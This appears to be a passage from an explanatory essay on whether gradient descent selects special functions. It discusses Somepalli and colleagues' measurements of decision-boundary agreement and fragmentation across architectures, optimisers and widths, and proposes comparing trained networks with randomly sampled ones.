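Changing the initial scale or the optimiser can change the function that one architecture learns, which rules out the strongest form of the rival account, that the architecture and data fix the boundary by themselves. In a homogeneous network, the share of parameter space that produces each boundary can't explain the effect of scale. Scaling down all the random weights doesn't move the network's boundary, so each boundary keeps the same share, but training from the smaller weights can still produce a different boundary.

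A weaker version of the claim is still defensible, in which gradient descent only selects among functions that are already typical. In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment, for example, the bent boundary learned with Adam was only slightly more accurate than the straight one.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision boundaries directly to see how much they vary in practice. They took three random CIFAR-10 training images, which define a plane in the space of all images, and recorded each network's predicted class at 2,500 points on that plane, in and slightly beyond the area around the three images. They defined the agreement between two networks as the share of points at which both predict the same class, averaged over 500 planes.

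Networks of the same architecture drew similar boundaries when trained from different initial weights. Convolutional networks also drew boundaries similar to one another's, with or without skip connections. Fully connected networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which process image patches without convolution or attention) differed from the convolutional networks and from each other. This suggests that architecture is a major influence. Predictions on images of random pixels also support this, since a DenseNet labelled every image a bird, while a vision transformer labelled them frogs or automobiles.

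Agreement between runs was far from complete and depended on the optimiser. The table gives the agreement between networks with the same architecture and optimiser. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) looks for weights around which the loss stays low.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
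| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that are each 95.3% accurate can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, but on the planes they disagreed at 16.3% of the points. Their boundaries therefore differ more between the images than you could tell from test accuracy. Somepalli and colleagues also trained networks to imitate another network's outputs. In almost every pairing, the imitator's boundary was closer to its teacher's than the boundary of an identically initialised network trained on the ordinary labels. So changing the training signal can move the boundary even when the architecture stays the same.

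### Fragmentation near the point of fitting

Somepalli and colleagues then varied the width of ResNet-18, with and without wrong labels on 20% of the training images. For each network, they counted the connected areas of a single predicted class on a plane and averaged the count over 1,000 planes. With the wrong labels, the count peaked sharply at about 10 filters in the first layers (the standard width is 64), just enough for the network to fit its training data. With clean labels, the peak was smaller and came at about 7. Networks with different initial weights also agreed least near the peak. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer areas and agreed more.

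Somepalli and colleagues attribute the fall in test error in wider networks to the disappearance of fragments that weren't needed to fit the data. Smaller areas around the wrong labels don't explain it, because mislabelled images in the wide networks sat near the middle of their areas, and their average distance to the boundary in random directions increased with width.

Both accounts can explain the peak. When a network is barely large enough to fit the data, few weight settings do so, and these may have to produce contorted functions. With more neurons, many more settings fit. Smooth functions might then account for the largest share of those settings, or gradient descent might have more solutions to select from.

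### Comparing boundaries from the two searches

Test accuracy alone can't separate the accounts. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task could disagree on a fifth of the test images, and on more of the space between them. A better experiment would apply Somepalli and colleagues' agreement measure to one architecture and one training set, and compare three kinds of pair:

- two networks drawn at random from those that fit the data;
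- two networks trained by gradient descent;
- one network of each kind.

If gradient descent only picks typical solutions, trained networks should agree with random ones as much as the networks in each group agree with each other. If it selects a special subset, the trained networks should agree with each other more than with the random ones. Repeating the test with different optimisers and initialisation scales would show whether the trained boundaries move while the distribution of random ones stays the same.

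Pakman and colleagues' sampler makes a small version feasible, because it passes through many binary networks that fit all 600 training images. Researchers could save some of these networks and plot their decision boundaries. For a full-sized network with real-valued weights, nobody yet has a practical way to draw a fair random sample of the settings that fit the training data.
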